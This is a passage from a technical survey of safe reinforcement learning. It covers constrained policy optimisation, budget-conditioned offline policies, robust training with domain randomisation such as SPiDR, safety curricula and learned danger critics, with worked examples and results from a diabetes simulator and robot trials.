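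Projection methods handle reward and the cost budget in separate steps. Projection-based constrained policy optimisation (PCPO) first takes a step that increases reward, ignoring the constraint, then moves the result to the nearest policy that meets the budget. A later method, CUP, also projects its updates back within the budget but estimates reward and cost differently. FOCOPS solves nearly the same problem as CPO without requiring that the network can represent the solution, then fits the network to it. CRPO uses no projection and instead takes a step to increase reward when the measured cost is within budget and a step to reduce cost when it is not.

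Putting cost reduction before reward can stop an agent from learning a safe way to earn reward. Wagner and colleagues show this for CPO with a zero budget in a two-decision task. One action in the first state leads to a second state, where the agent can choose between a harmless action and one that may incur cost. The best policy is to go to the second state and choose the harmless action. An agent that still sometimes chooses the costly action can reduce its cost by avoiding the second state, and CPO never again makes going there more likely. Their method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a set fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, so the agent can still learn to choose the harmless action.

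### What the guarantee covers

All these methods estimate J_c from episodes in the training environments. If training succeeds, the policy's average cost there is at most d. Some methods also provide guarantees during training. Mestres and colleagues, for example, build on a framework that keeps the policy within its constraint throughout learning with high probability. The estimates still come from the training environment, however, and an average cost below d can include rare catastrophes.

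Optimisation also tends to use up any safety margin. At an exact solution of the Lagrangian problem,

λ(J_c(π) − d) = 0.

When λ is above zero, J_c(π) equals d, which means that the best policy uses the whole budget whenever the budget forces the agent to give up reward. If the same behaviour has even a slightly higher cost in a new environment, the policy exceeds its limit. A designer can leave a margin by training with a stricter budget. For example, training with a budget of 7 when the real limit is 10 allows for a 43% increase in cost, but the designer has to guess the likely increase in advance.

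A small change in the dynamics can cause a large increase. Suppose that after any state and action, the probability of any outcome differs by at most ε between the training environment e and a new environment e′. If each step costs at most c and an episode lasts T steps, then

|J_c(π, e′) − J_c(π, e)| ≤ c · ε · T(T − 1)/2.

The differences accumulate, so the probability of being in any given set of states can differ by ε after one step, 2ε after two, and so on. With c = 1, ε = 0.01 and T = 50, the limit is 12.25, which is more than a budget of 10. For episodes longer than about 200 steps, the limit exceeds T, the highest possible cost, and so rules nothing out. Real differences may partly cancel, but meeting the budget in training does not rule out this worst case. According to Zubia, in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, earlier work made transfer safe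 only if the new environment kept the safety-related dynamics.

The multiplier cannot correct the policy after training ends, because it affects behaviour only through updates to the network's weights, which are frozen at deployment. In the worked example, suppose the floor of a new building is slippery and the cost rises to 30. Another update would raise λ from 1.3 to 2.3, but without a policy step afterwards, the agent would act as before. CPO's cost-cutting step also stops when training ends. Continuing to train in the new building would restore the feedback, but the agent would incur cost while it learned, and the deployment would no longer be zero-shot. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent adapts from its record of past steps, but the multiplier is likewise used only during pretraining.

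### Eight algorithms on unseen patients

Kwon and colleagues used their diabetes simulator to test how much safety such methods lose. Every five minutes, the agent recommends a dose of insulin, a meal, both or neither. It receives a noisy glucose reading and its trend, the insulin and carbohydrate still active in the body, the time of day and the next scheduled meal, but no information about traits that differ between patients, such as how strongly they respond to insulin. The cost rises as glucose moves out of the safe range, and it rises faster for low glucose, which is more dangerous in the short term. The reward is mainly how much the action lowers predicted risk over the next two hours compared with doing nothing, so it partly measures the same thing as the cost.

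The nine cohorts covered every combination of three age groups (children, adolescents and adults) and three conditions (type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, and type 2 with and without one). For each cohort, the researchers used every algorithm to train a separate policy on a single virtual patient for five million steps, in one-day episodes with a cost budget of 100. They then tested each policy on the nine other patients in the cohort for seven simulated days, without further training. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

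They report two clinical measures. Time in range is the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index averages a penalty that is zero at about 112 mg/dL and reaches about 7.7 at either end of that range. A policy was supposed to keep time in range above 80% and the risk index below 5.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
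|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.36% | 77.70% | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| FOCOPS | 88.08% | 75.42% | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CPO | 87.28% | 76.73% | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.29% | 75.20% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| CRPO | 84.94% | 74.50% | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| RCPO | 82.98% | 74.09% | 4.70 | 6.40 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.79% | 74.43% | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| PCPO | 36.74% | 38.75% | 20.34 | 19.97 |

(RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian are also multiplier methods, built on different policy updates from PPO-Lagrangian.)

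Seven of the eight algorithms met both requirements on the training patients, and all seven missed both on the unseen ones. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. CPO's drop amounts to about two and a half more hours a day outside the safe range. PCPO's poor scores, which Kwon and colleagues treat as a training failure, are little evidence against projection in general, because CUP also uses projection and had the highest time in range in both groups.

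The choice of algorithm made less difference to time in range on unseen patients, where the seven algorithms varied by 3.6 points, than on the training patients, where they varied by 6.6. The algorithms with the best training scores tended to lose the most on unseen patients. The ranking on unseen patients is uncertain because there were only three seeds and standard deviations were as high as 4.9 points.

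Most of the failures on unseen patients involved low glucose. In type 1 diabetes, the rate of low-glucose events under CPO was 12.43%, against 0.34% for high glucose. They occurred even though the simulator blocks insulin when the glucose reading is below 70 mg/dL and limits how often patients can inject. One plausible explanation is that doses suited to the training patient were too large for patients who respond more strongly to insulin.

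The algorithms were trained under a cost budget of 100 per one-day episode, not under the clinical requirements used for these figures. Kwon and colleagues checked that policies with lower cost also had lower clinical risk, but the table does not show whether cost on unseen patients exceeded 100. The longer test episodes do not explain the drop, because the scores on the training patients also come from seven-day episodes.

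The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the paper's separate results for each condition give averages for unseen patients that are up to about four points higher. CPO's results for the three conditions are 81.7%, 82.3% and 75.8%, which average 80.0% rather than 76.73%. On these figures, CPO would drop by about seven points and would meet the 80% requirement in two of the three conditions.

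### The objection to a single training patient

An agent trained on only one patient is likely to do worse on others, whatever the training method. Nothing in its training discourages it from relying on that patient's response to insulin, just as an agent trained on one lava layout has no reason to look for the lava. In their slides on the work, the researchers say that the constraint failed to carry over "as we expected".

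Kwon and colleagues give two reasons for the design. The first is that data from individual patients are scarce, so a real controller might have to learn from very few people. This is a fair reason to study the case, although a developer with little clinical data could still train on many of the simulator's thirty patients. The second is that training on a single patient prevents the agent from memorising a variety of physiological traits and forces it to learn general dynamics. This is less convincing, because the agent can do well by learning only that patient's traits.

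A comparison with policies trained on several patients would have shown how much of the drop comes from training on only one. Training on more patients might not remove the drop entirely, because the policies were small networks without memory. They had only indirect clues to a new patient's insulin response and might have settled on a compromise dose that suited nobody well. The benchmark also has no unconstrained algorithm, so it cannot show whether constrained training makes the drop larger or smaller. The results show that none of the seven methods that worked on one patient kept its safety margin on the others, which is a narrower conclusion than Kwon and colleagues' claim that the gap is a "structural limitation" of enforcing constraints during training. Their remedy is a shield that checks the policy's recommendations against predicted glucose at run time.

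### Policies that take the budget as an input

A policy trained with a multiplier has one budget built into its weights, so changing the budget usually means training again. Some offline methods, which learn from a fixed record of past episodes, avoid this by giving the budget to the policy as an input. One of the first was the constrained decision transformer (CDT), from 2023. It labels each recorded step with the reward and the cost still to come in that episode:

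R_t = r_t + … + r_T and C_t = c_t + … + c_T.

The network learns to predict the recorded action from the recent states, actions and labels. At deployment, the user enters a target reward and a cost budget, and the program subtracts each reward and cost from these totals as it occurs. If the budget is 10 and the agent has incurred a cost of 7, the network receives a remaining budget of 3 and chooses actions like those taken in recorded episodes with 3 units of cost still to come.

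The user can ask for a combination of reward and cost that no behaviour achieves, such as a very high reward at almost no cost. Su, Peng and colleagues argue in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that treating the two inputs alike makes these policies unreliable, and that the budget should be a rigid limit and the reward a flexible target.

*GAS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by estimating, from the data, the best reward achievable within the budget. Taking the highest recorded reward would favour lucky episodes, so it uses expectile regression, which weights an error by α when the estimate is too low and by 1 − α when it is too high. With α = 0.9 and two equally common rewards of 0 and 10, the estimate is 9, whereas ordinary regression would give 5. GAS also labels shorter segments of each episode, so that the policy can combine good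 segments from different episodes.

Liu and colleagues tested GAS on twelve simulated robot tasks. With budgets of 10%, 20% and 30% of each task's maximum cost, its average cost stayed within budget on all twelve, while CDT exceeded the budget on eight. On the eight tasks from one of the two test suites, GAS earned a reward of 0.66 and CDT earned 0.67, where 1 is the highest recorded reward. Without retraining, GAS also kept its cost below budgets ranging from 10% to 90%. However, these were close to the budgets used in its training, which are drawn at random between a segment's actual cost and the maximum and so cover a wide range.

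Keeping to several budgets at once is harder, since a combination can be new even if each budget is familiar. Ni, You and colleagues (2026), in *CORMA*, trained simulated robots with up to three separate budgets, for collisions or leaving an area, for moving too fast and for moving too slowly. They measure how far a new combination κ is from a familiar one κ′ by

√((1/N) Σ((κ_i − κ′_i)/κ′_i)²),

where N is the number of budgets, and they use the closest familiar combination. If that is (20, 20, 20), the new combination (10, 20, 30) is at a distance of about 0.41.

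CORMA trains a separate network for each constraint to predict a suitable reward target and the uncertainty of that prediction. A router network weights the predictions, and the combined target favours the more certain ones. Suppose the collision network predicts 60 with a variance of 25, the speed network predicts 90 with a variance of 100, and the router weights them equally. The combined target is centred on 66, close to the collision network's more certain and more cautious prediction. A final network chooses actions to match this target and the remaining budgets.

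On ten tasks, CORMA's average cost was within every budget, while a version of CDT adapted to several constraints stayed within every budget on only one. Without the separate networks and the router, CORMA exceeded at least one budget on six of them. Ni and colleagues then tested combinations of three budgets that were not used in training, on a task in which a drone flies in a circle. CORMA kept all three costs within budget even for the combinations furthest from those used in training, while the other methods' violations grew as the combinations became less similar to the training ones.

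### A new budget in a familiar environment

In the tests of both GAS and CORMA, the agents acted in the same tasks that had supplied their data. The policies had learned the costs of various behaviours in environment e, so they could choose a behaviour that fit the budget and keep J_c(π, e) ≤ d for many values of d. Neither set of tests measured whether a policy would be safe in an unseen environment e′, which requires J_c(π, e′) ≤ d even though the same behaviours may have different costs there.

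One advantage of a budget-conditioned policy over a policy trained with a multiplier is that its remaining budget falls as it incurs cost. Suppose a robot earns reward each time it crosses a marked zone, and each crossing incurred a cost of 4 in training. With a budget of 12, a policy trained with a multiplier for that budget crosses three times. If the zones in a new building are wider and each crossing incurs a cost of 7, it still crosses three times, for a total of 21. A budget-conditioned policy has 5 units left after its first crossing, which was enough for another crossing in its training data, so it crosses again and stops at a total of 14. Its violation is 2 instead of 9, but it still exceeds the budget because it relies on the old cost of a crossing.

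*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies a similar weakness in agents that adapt from their interaction history. When the environment shifts, the remaining budget affects their actions only through a policy already fixed in training, and nothing checks an action against its predicted future cost. The agent must also be able to observe cost during deployment to track the remaining budget.

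## Robust training across many simulated environments

Each controller in the diabetes benchmark learned from a single virtual patient. Developers with a simulator can vary the training by changing its settings between episodes. In domain randomisation, they train one policy across many simulated environments, drawing physical parameters such as mass, friction and motor strength at random for each. This has become the usual way to prepare a robot policy for the move from simulator to hardware. Developers hope that a policy that copes with all the simulated environments will also cope with the real one.

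### A limit on the average simulator

Write ξ for the list of parameters that defines one simulated environment. The direct extension of the CMDP to domain randomisation is

maximise E_ξ[J_r(π, ξ)] subject to E_ξ[J_c(π, ξ)] ≤ d,

where both averages run over the distribution from which the program draws ξ. Little else has to change. The program runs the simulators in parallel, pools the episodes and passes them to an ordinary constrained algorithm such as CRPO or a Lagrangian method.

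A policy can satisfy a limit on average safety cost across simulators and still be unsafe in one of them. For example, a policy with a cost of 2 in nine simulators and 60 in the tenth, where the floor is icy, has a mean cost of 7.8 and so meets a limit of 10. Training can even favour such a policy if driving fast earns more reward everywhere and causes crashes only on ice, because the low costs on the nine dry floors keep the average within the limit.

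Errors in the simulators can cause constraint violations even without any averaging. *SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) proves this with a small example. The agent makes one choice, then lands in either a state that gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step, or a state that gives neither. Suppose that in every simulator, action A leads to the costly state with probability 0.55 and action B with probability 0.50, while the real probabilities are only 0.05 higher, at 0.60 and 0.55. With γ = 0.9, the costly state adds 9 to the discounted cost, so action A has an expected cost of 4.95 in simulation and 5.40 in reality. If the budget is 4.95, training selects A because it earns more reward and exactly meets the limit in simulation, but A violates the constraint in reality, where only B is safe.

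Widening the range of simulators does not always help. In a simulated car task, As and colleagues varied a throttle parameter that controls how fast the car can go, first between 0.4 and 0.6 and eventually between 0.1 and 0.9. The policy exceeded its budget in the test environment even with the widest range.

### Worst cases and risk measures

A robust CMDP replaces the averages with worst cases:

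maximise min_ξ J_r(π, ξ) subject to max_ξ J_c(π, ξ) ≤ d,

where ξ ranges over an uncertainty set, the environments that the designer considers possible. The policy that costs 60 on ice now fails the constraint. If the real environment belongs to the set, any policy that satisfies the robust constraint is within budget there too.

This problem is much harder to solve, because the worst environment depends on the policy and the program has to search for it again as the policy changes. As and colleagues point out that the worst environment for reward may also differ from the worst one for cost. For example, a delivery robot might be slowest on thick carpet but crash most on ice. In a single environment, a Lagrangian method can treat r − λc as an ordinary reward and learn from ordinary episodes. In the robust problem, the reward term comes from the carpet simulator and the cost term from the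 ice simulator, so no single simulator produces episodes of the combined problem.

Some methods look for bad outcomes without searching through simulators. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* constructs virtual worst-case transitions for learning and leaves data collection unchanged.

Risk measures fall between the average and the worst case. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), for example, is the mean over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For the policy with a cost of 2 in nine simulators and 60 in the tenth, the icy one, the CVaR is 7.8 at α = 1, 31 at α = 0.2 and 60 at α = 0.1. The policy meets a budget of 10 at α = 0.8, where the CVaR is 9.25, but exceeds it at α = 0.7, where the CVaR is 10.3. The Wang transform shifts weight smoothly towards bad outcomes instead of ignoring the good ones. At one setting, it would raise the icy simulator's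 weight from 10% to about 30%, giving a weighted cost of about 19.

Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built their method, RAMU, on such measures. RAMU applies the weighting at every step, not to the total cost of an episode. To update its estimate of the future cost after a state and action, it averages over the outcomes under many possible dynamics, giving more weight to the bad ones. Queeney and Benosman prove that this is equivalent to a robust problem with a particular uncertainty set. With CVaR, for instance, an imaginary adversary may multiply the probability of any possible dynamics by up to 1/α, so at α = 0.2 it could raise the icy floor's share from 10% to 50%. RAMU gets this robustness without training an adversary, but the designer still has to choose the distribution over dynamics and the risk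 level.

### How SPiDR charges for uncertain steps

SPiDR keeps domain randomisation and changes only the cost that the agent receives in training. It starts from a bound on the cost in the real environment:

J_c(π, real) ≤ E_ξ[J_c(π, ξ)] + E_ξ E_(s,a)[(γL / (1 − γ)) · D_ξ(s, a)].

The states and actions (s, a) in the second term are those the policy visits in simulation. D_ξ(s, a) is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and the real next state, which is the average distance the simulator's predictions would have to be moved for their distribution to match reality. L is the largest change in expected future cost, in the real environment, per unit of distance between two states. An error of size D in one step can therefore change the expected future cost by at most γLD, and adding up the discounted errors of all steps gives the factor 1/(1 − γ).

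Suppose γ is 0.99, L is 0.5 units of cost per centimetre, and the simulators are wrong by 0.1 centimetres per step on average. The second term is then 99 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 4.95. A policy with a cost of 7 in simulation could have a cost of up to 11.95 in reality, which exceeds a budget of 10.

A policy can reduce this term by staying away from states in which the simulators are inaccurate. As and colleagues therefore add the mismatch to the cost of each step, using the largest mismatch over all ξ:

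c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + (γL / (1 − γ)) · max_ξ D_ξ(s, a).

Their safety theorem follows because the average of the penalised cost c̃ over the simulators is at least as large as the real cost. A policy that keeps the penalised cost within d therefore also keeps the real cost within d.

Nobody can calculate this penalty without data from the real environment, since both L and D are unknown. SPiDR replaces it with λv(s, a), where λ is a constant that the designer fixes before training (unlike the Lagrange multiplier, it does not adjust itself) and v measures how much n simulators disagree about the next state:

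v(s, a) = Σ_j Var(s_1,j, …, s_n,j).

Here s_i,j is component j of the next state that simulator i predicts. If a car's only state variable is its position, four simulators might predict 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 metres when it brakes gently, a variance of 0.005. When it brakes hard in a bend, they might predict 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 metres, a variance of 0.2. With λ = 5, the first step adds 0.025 to the cost and the second adds 1, which is the cost of one unsafe step in many tasks.

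The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Draw N sets of parameters for collecting episodes, and for each of them another n sets for measuring disagreement.
2. In each of the N simulators, let the policy choose an action, and record the reward, the cost and the next state.
3. Simulate the same action from the same state in the n additional simulators, and calculate v from their predictions.
4. Store the step with cost c + λv, and continue from the next state found in step 2.
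5. Pass the stored episodes to any constrained algorithm, and repeat as the policy improves.

A simpler precaution is to train with a stricter budget, which amounts to adding the same margin in every state. As and colleagues tried this on a real car with training budgets of 7.5 and 0. The stricter budgets lowered the real cost, but the car still broke its constraint. At a budget of zero, the algorithm found no policy that met the constraint in simulation. A uniform margin also makes the agent give up reward in states where the simulators are accurate and caution achieves little.

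### Trials on a car and a walking robot

As and colleagues trained SPiDR policies entirely in simulation, then tested them on two real machines. A fast remote-controlled car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving its arena. Collisions incurred a cost that grew with the car's kinetic energy. A Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 whenever any joint moved past 75% of its limit, because extreme joint positions can make the legs collide and the robot fall. Each policy had five trials on the car or ten on the Go1.

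SPiDR met the safety constraint on both machines. Ordinary domain randomisation met it in simulation but violated it by a wide margin in reality. Repeating the Go1 experiment with PPO in place of the original learning algorithm gave the same result, so the benefit does not seem to depend on one algorithm.

Caution did little to reduce reward in these trials. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward between simulation and reality. On the car, SPiDR earned more than domain randomisation, whose faster policies often overshot the goal.

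On the Go1, RAMU followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without a fall. This is weak evidence against risk measures in general. RAMU was trained with its default settings in a single nominal simulator, as in its published implementation, and As and colleagues think the lack of domain randomisation is the main reason for the falls. They note that RAMU could be combined with domain randomisation but did not test this.

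The researchers also ran six tasks with both training and testing in simulation. In five of them, the test environments varied at least one parameter that training had kept fixed. The simulated walker, for instance, trained with varying motor strength but a fixed torso length, and then had to walk with longer and shorter torsos. In the sixth task, a car trained on a simple steering model and was tested on a more realistic one with tyre forces and motor dynamics.

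SPiDR met the constraint on all six tasks, which neither domain randomisation nor training in one simulator did. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on the four tasks from a benchmark that RAMU's designers had used. On the car task, SPiDR was the only method that met the constraint. SPiDR also met it in a version of one task where the policy's only input was small greyscale images, although the penalty was still calculated from the simulator's exact state.

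SPiDR needs few additional simulators to estimate disagreement. As and colleagues varied the number of simulators, n, from 1 to 128 on three of the tasks, and with eight or more the cost stayed within budget on all three. With up to 32, training took only slightly longer than ordinary domain randomisation. At n = 1 the variance is always zero, so the penalty disappears and the method reduces to domain randomisation.

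### Errors that every simulator shares

The safety theorem assumes the true mismatch penalty, but the experiments used λv. For the guarantee to carry over, λv has to be at least as large as the mismatch term on average over the steps that the policy takes. As and colleagues support this with a second bound, which holds with high probability for any given state and action:

max_ξ D_ξ(s, a) ≤ C₁v(s, a) + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n.

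The C's do not depend on the state or action, and ε limits how far the real dynamics, and those of any one simulator, can be from the average of the simulators. Adding simulators shrinks the last two terms but not C₂ε, the error that remains when all the simulators are wrong in the same way.

Suppose every simulator of a warehouse has a dry floor, but the real floor has an oil patch in one corner. If the simulators all predict nearly the same movement across that corner, v is close to zero there, even though they may differ in the robot's mass. Increasing λ does not help, since any multiple of zero is zero. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the predictions always have some minimum spread. A large enough λ can then cover the shared error, but the penalty still depends on how much the simulators disagree, not on how large the error is.

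SPiDR nevertheless succeeded on the simulated car, where all the training simulators lacked tyre forces, probably because the simulators disagreed most about fast, abrupt driving, which is also when tyres slip. In a task where a cart must swing up a pole, As and colleagues found that v generally rose with the strength of the action and peaked near the upright position, where small differences have large effects. A penalty on disagreement can therefore prevent accidents whose causes are missing from every simulator, provided that they happen in situations where the simulators disagree. It would not help with an oil patch in a place where the simulators agree.

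The variance can also come from random state transitions. In the example with two actions, the simulators have identical dynamics, but each draws its next state at random. If the two outcomes lie one unit apart, v is about 0.2475 for action A and 0.25 for action B, so B gets a slightly larger penalty even though it is safer. This matters less in physics simulators with little or no randomness, where differences between predictions come mostly from the parameters.

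The theorem also assumes that L is finite, meaning that a small change in state causes only a small change in expected future cost. The Go1's cost jumps from 0 to 1 when a joint crosses its threshold, and no finite L bounds such a jump. The theorem therefore does not strictly apply to that trial, and the evidence that SPiDR is safe there comes from the trial's results.

In all six simulated tasks, the average penalty was larger than the measured gap between training and test cost, though only slightly for the walking humanoid. A developer about to use a new robot cannot make this comparison, because the real cost is still unknown.

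The choice of λ raises the same problem. As and colleagues recommend estimating the typical size of v in simulation and choosing λ so that λv is about as large as the cost. The developer then starts on the real robot with the largest λ in a plausible range and lowers it until the measured cost is close to the budget. Only the first deployment is zero-shot, and it is safe only if the starting λ is high enough, which the developer has to judge from knowledge of the simulator.

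### Lost reward and impossible constraints

Every penalty on uncertainty rules out some policies. The agent may avoid a high-reward route that would have been safe in reality, only because the simulators' predictions for it differ. SPiDR's theorem does not limit how much reward the agent can lose this way. In a pole-balancing test, a single value of λ kept the cost within budget for every range of motor strength that As and colleagues tried, but the agent lost some reward, and the amount varied with the range.

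When an agent is too uncertain about which environment it is in, there may be no policy that satisfies the constraint in all of them. Suppose a robot has to pass through one of two corridors. The left one is slippery in half of the environments and the right one in the other half, and the robot cannot tell which. Crossing the slippery corridor has a cost of 30 and crossing the dry one has a cost of zero. A policy that goes left with probability q has an expected cost of 30q where the left corridor is slippery and 30(1 − q) where the right one is, so its worst-case expected cost is at least 15. No policy can meet a budget of 10, even though every environment has a route with zero cost. The expected cost averaged over environments is also 15 for every q.

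A policy with memory could avoid the problem if it could test the floor cautiously and infer which corridor is dry. SPiDR's analysis and most of its experiments use policies that react only to the current state, but according to the paper, the results extend to policies that use the history.

A robot that can safely stand still always has a feasible policy, though standing still may earn no reward. Many machines lack this option. A drone in a gust of wind has to act to stay in the air, and even its most cautious policy may still exceed the safety budget in the worst environment. As and colleagues assume that the penalised problem has a solution, and write that otherwise the developer needs a better simulator or a safe way to learn on the real system. Zubia suggests shrinking the uncertainty set to the largest one for which a safe policy exists. This makes the problem solvable, but the safety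 guarantee no longer covers the excluded environments.

### Disturbing the agent's actions

Domain randomisation requires the designer to name the parameters that might change. Zubia's method disturbs the agent's actions during training instead, so it needs no such list. A push that is slightly too strong or in the wrong direction has much the same effect as a lighter robot or a slippery floor.

The method first trains a policy, called the guide, to move around safely without any particular task. It then uses the guide to protect a second policy, the student, which learns the task in the new environment. The student acts until it incurs a cost, and then the guide takes over. Zubia compared three ways to make the guide robust: random noise in its actions, an adversary that partly controls them to raise the cost, and an entropy bonus. With noise, the executed action is (1 − α) times the guide's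 choice plus α times a random disturbance.

A theorem connects robustness in training to safety afterwards. If the guide is safe under all dynamics within some distance δ of the training dynamics, and all possible new environments lie within that distance, then the guide is safe in all of them. The main difficulty is establishing that these conditions hold. Larger disturbances should correspond to a larger δ, but the exact relation is known only in special cases, so Zubia relied on experiments.

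The robot had to avoid hazards in Safety-Gymnasium. Zubia tested each guide on an 8×8 grid of mass and friction values, ranging from 0.5 to 1.5 times those used in training. The table gives the highest and average expected cost over the 64 combinations for some of the guides with random noise.

| Noise weight α | One hazard, worst | One hazard, average | Five hazards, worst | Five hazards, average | Eight hazards and eight vases, worst | Eight hazards and eight vases, average |
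|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 805.1 | 316.7 | 862.6 | 268.6 | 536.9 | 89.3 |
| 0.12 | 873.5 | 438.1 | 842.8 | 179.2 | 89.7 | 34.2 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 91.3 | 21.5 | 286.2 | 126.5 |
| 0.29 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 95.7 | 18.1 | 859.0 | 168.2 |

With one hazard, the guides with noise weights of 0.23 and 0.29 were safe almost everywhere. With eight hazards and eight vases, the same weights gave a higher average cost than no noise. The best result there came from a weight of 0.12, which had made matters worse with one hazard. The training budgets were 5, 8 and 25, and if the table uses the same scale, no guide with five or more hazards met its budget even on average. Each figure comes from only one batch of guides, and Zubia warns against drawing conclusions about the best α. The results for the adversary were similarly uneven. Entropy weights of 0.1 or more prevented the guide from learning a proper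 policy.

A guide that is safe itself may still fail to keep its student safe. One guide had low costs across the whole grid but protected its student very poorly in the worst environments. In another test, the robot was 50% heavier and friction was halved. A student with a robust guide was almost completely safe in its first attempts, whereas a student with an ordinary guide incurred substantial cost. This second stage is not zero-shot, since the student keeps learning in the new environment.

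### Choosing which environments come first

A training program can change the distribution it draws environments from as the agent improves. This is called a curriculum, and it usually moves from easy environments to hard ones. A curriculum can also give more weight to rare cases, which count for little in an average. In *Risk-aware Curriculum Generation for Heavy-tailed Task Distributions*, Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2023) trained agents more often on rare and risky tasks and obtained higher returns on both rare and frequent tasks. However, they measured only reward and did not include a separate cost.

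A curriculum that considers only reward can lead an agent into danger. *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a maze where the agent starts at the bottom left and a hazardous area separates it from the final goals along the top. CURROT, an established curriculum method, first placed goals near the start, then moved them in small steps towards the top, through the hazardous area. The agent then had to either enter the hazardous area or fail the task.

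Their own method, safe curriculum generation (SCG), also takes cost into account when it chooses tasks:

1. At first it favours tasks in which the agent has incurred little cost.
2. Once the median cost of the selected tasks falls below a threshold, it favours tasks with high reward.
3. Once the median reward is high enough too, it moves the tasks towards the final distribution, keeping to those in which the agent's estimated cost is low and its estimated reward is high.

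In the maze, SCG moved the goals up a safe corridor on the right. Its limit on cost applies to each selected task, so nine easy environments cannot offset a tenth with a cost of 60. However, the algorithm that updates the policy still uses an average.

Koprulu and colleagues compared SCG with five existing curriculum methods and three simpler baselines in the maze and in two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, one of which involved pushing a box. All three tasks had a cost budget of zero. SCG's final policies had zero cost and the highest success rate in all three. In each task, SCG also had the smallest total excess cost during training among the methods that matched this result. In the box-pushing task, training SCG without its initial preference for low cost produced unsafe final policies in several runs.

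These results concern familiar kinds of environment, since the tasks differed only in the goal's position and how close the agent had to get to it. The agent received both as input, and the hazards and dynamics did not change. The policies were safe and successful when tested on individual goals from the final distribution, except at some goals just above the hazards in one task. Reducing accidents during training also matters little in a simulator, where crashes are harmless. It would matter if later stages used real hardware, but even then SCG does not guarantee any limit on the violations.

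Other curricula change the environment itself. Toonen and Simão (2025), in *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning*, train a constrained agent in a series of environments that gradually approach the one in which it will work. Each change is small so that what the agent has learned carries over. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that generates scenarios in sequence to strengthen a probabilistic safety guarantee. The method places safety constraints on a latent space, a compressed numerical description of scenarios, and uses them to decide what to generate next. Such a generator can direct training towards dangerous scenarios that random sampling would rarely produce, but only if its latent space can represent them.

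## Features and critics learned from past unsafe events

Accidents during training provide evidence about what leads to harm, but most training methods use it only to adjust the policy. A separate network can also learn from the accidents to estimate how much danger the agent is in. This estimate can serve as a penalty on the agent's reward, an extra input to its policy or a filter on its actions. Kenton and colleagues' blocking classifier was such a filter, but it predicted danger only one step ahead. Other networks predict further ahead, and researchers have transferred some of them to new tasks and new dynamics.

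### Penalties for approaching a past catastrophe

An agent that has learned to avoid accidents can later forget how. A DQN typically trains on a store of recent experience, and once that store no longer contains catastrophes, training stops keeping the Q-values of fatal actions low. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2016) found that DQNs kept repeating the same fatal mistakes for as long as they trained. This happened even in a game with only two moves, where the player earns more the higher it stands on a hill and dies if it walks off the edge.

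Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network F(s) that estimates the chance of a catastrophe within the next k steps. After each catastrophe, the program labels the k states before it as dangerous and the earlier states of that episode as safe. F trains on equal numbers of both, even when catastrophes become rare. The program then subtracts λF(next state) from the DQN's training target, where the constant λ sets the strength of the fear. With k = 5, agents on the hill stopped dying within 14 runs. On the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, k = 5 worked only sometimes. In the failed attempts, F rose only in the last five moves before the fall, when the cart could no longer keep the pole up, so Lipton and colleagues raised k to 20. They tested every agent in the environment where it had trained, so the results show that intrinsic fear prevents forgetting but don't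 show whether it works in unseen environments.

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, extended the idea so that the agent does not have to die first. Their agent stores a few dangerous sequences demonstrated by someone else, and receives a penalty when its last three observations resemble one of them. It stores sequences because an agent that fears a single image, such as one of another car, may avoid all cars and never learn to drive among them.

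### Steps to the next unsafe state

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) present Safety Representations for Policy Learning (SRPL) in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*. The method gives the policy an additional input, an estimate of how many steps away the next unsafe state is. It leaves the reward and cost unchanged, whereas a penalty changes what the agent tries to achieve.

Agents can become too cautious after accidents, which motivates learning features and critics from past unsafe events. Mani and colleagues trained a DQN on small island grids where entering water ends the episode with a penalty. After early accidents, the DQN assigned low Q-values to every state and moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until time ran out. A second DQN, which also received the true distance to the nearest water, learned which cells were risky, explored the rest and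 reached the goal.

In most tasks nobody supplies this distance, so SRPL learns a substitute from the agent's own record. Suppose an agent in the lava grid enters the lava on its seventh move, and the designer has set a horizon of five steps. At the end of the episode, the program counts backwards from the lava:

| State | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves until lava | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
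| Label | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A label of 5 means the agent stayed out of the lava for the whole horizon or entered it only at the end. If an episode contains no unsafe state, every state in it gets this label.

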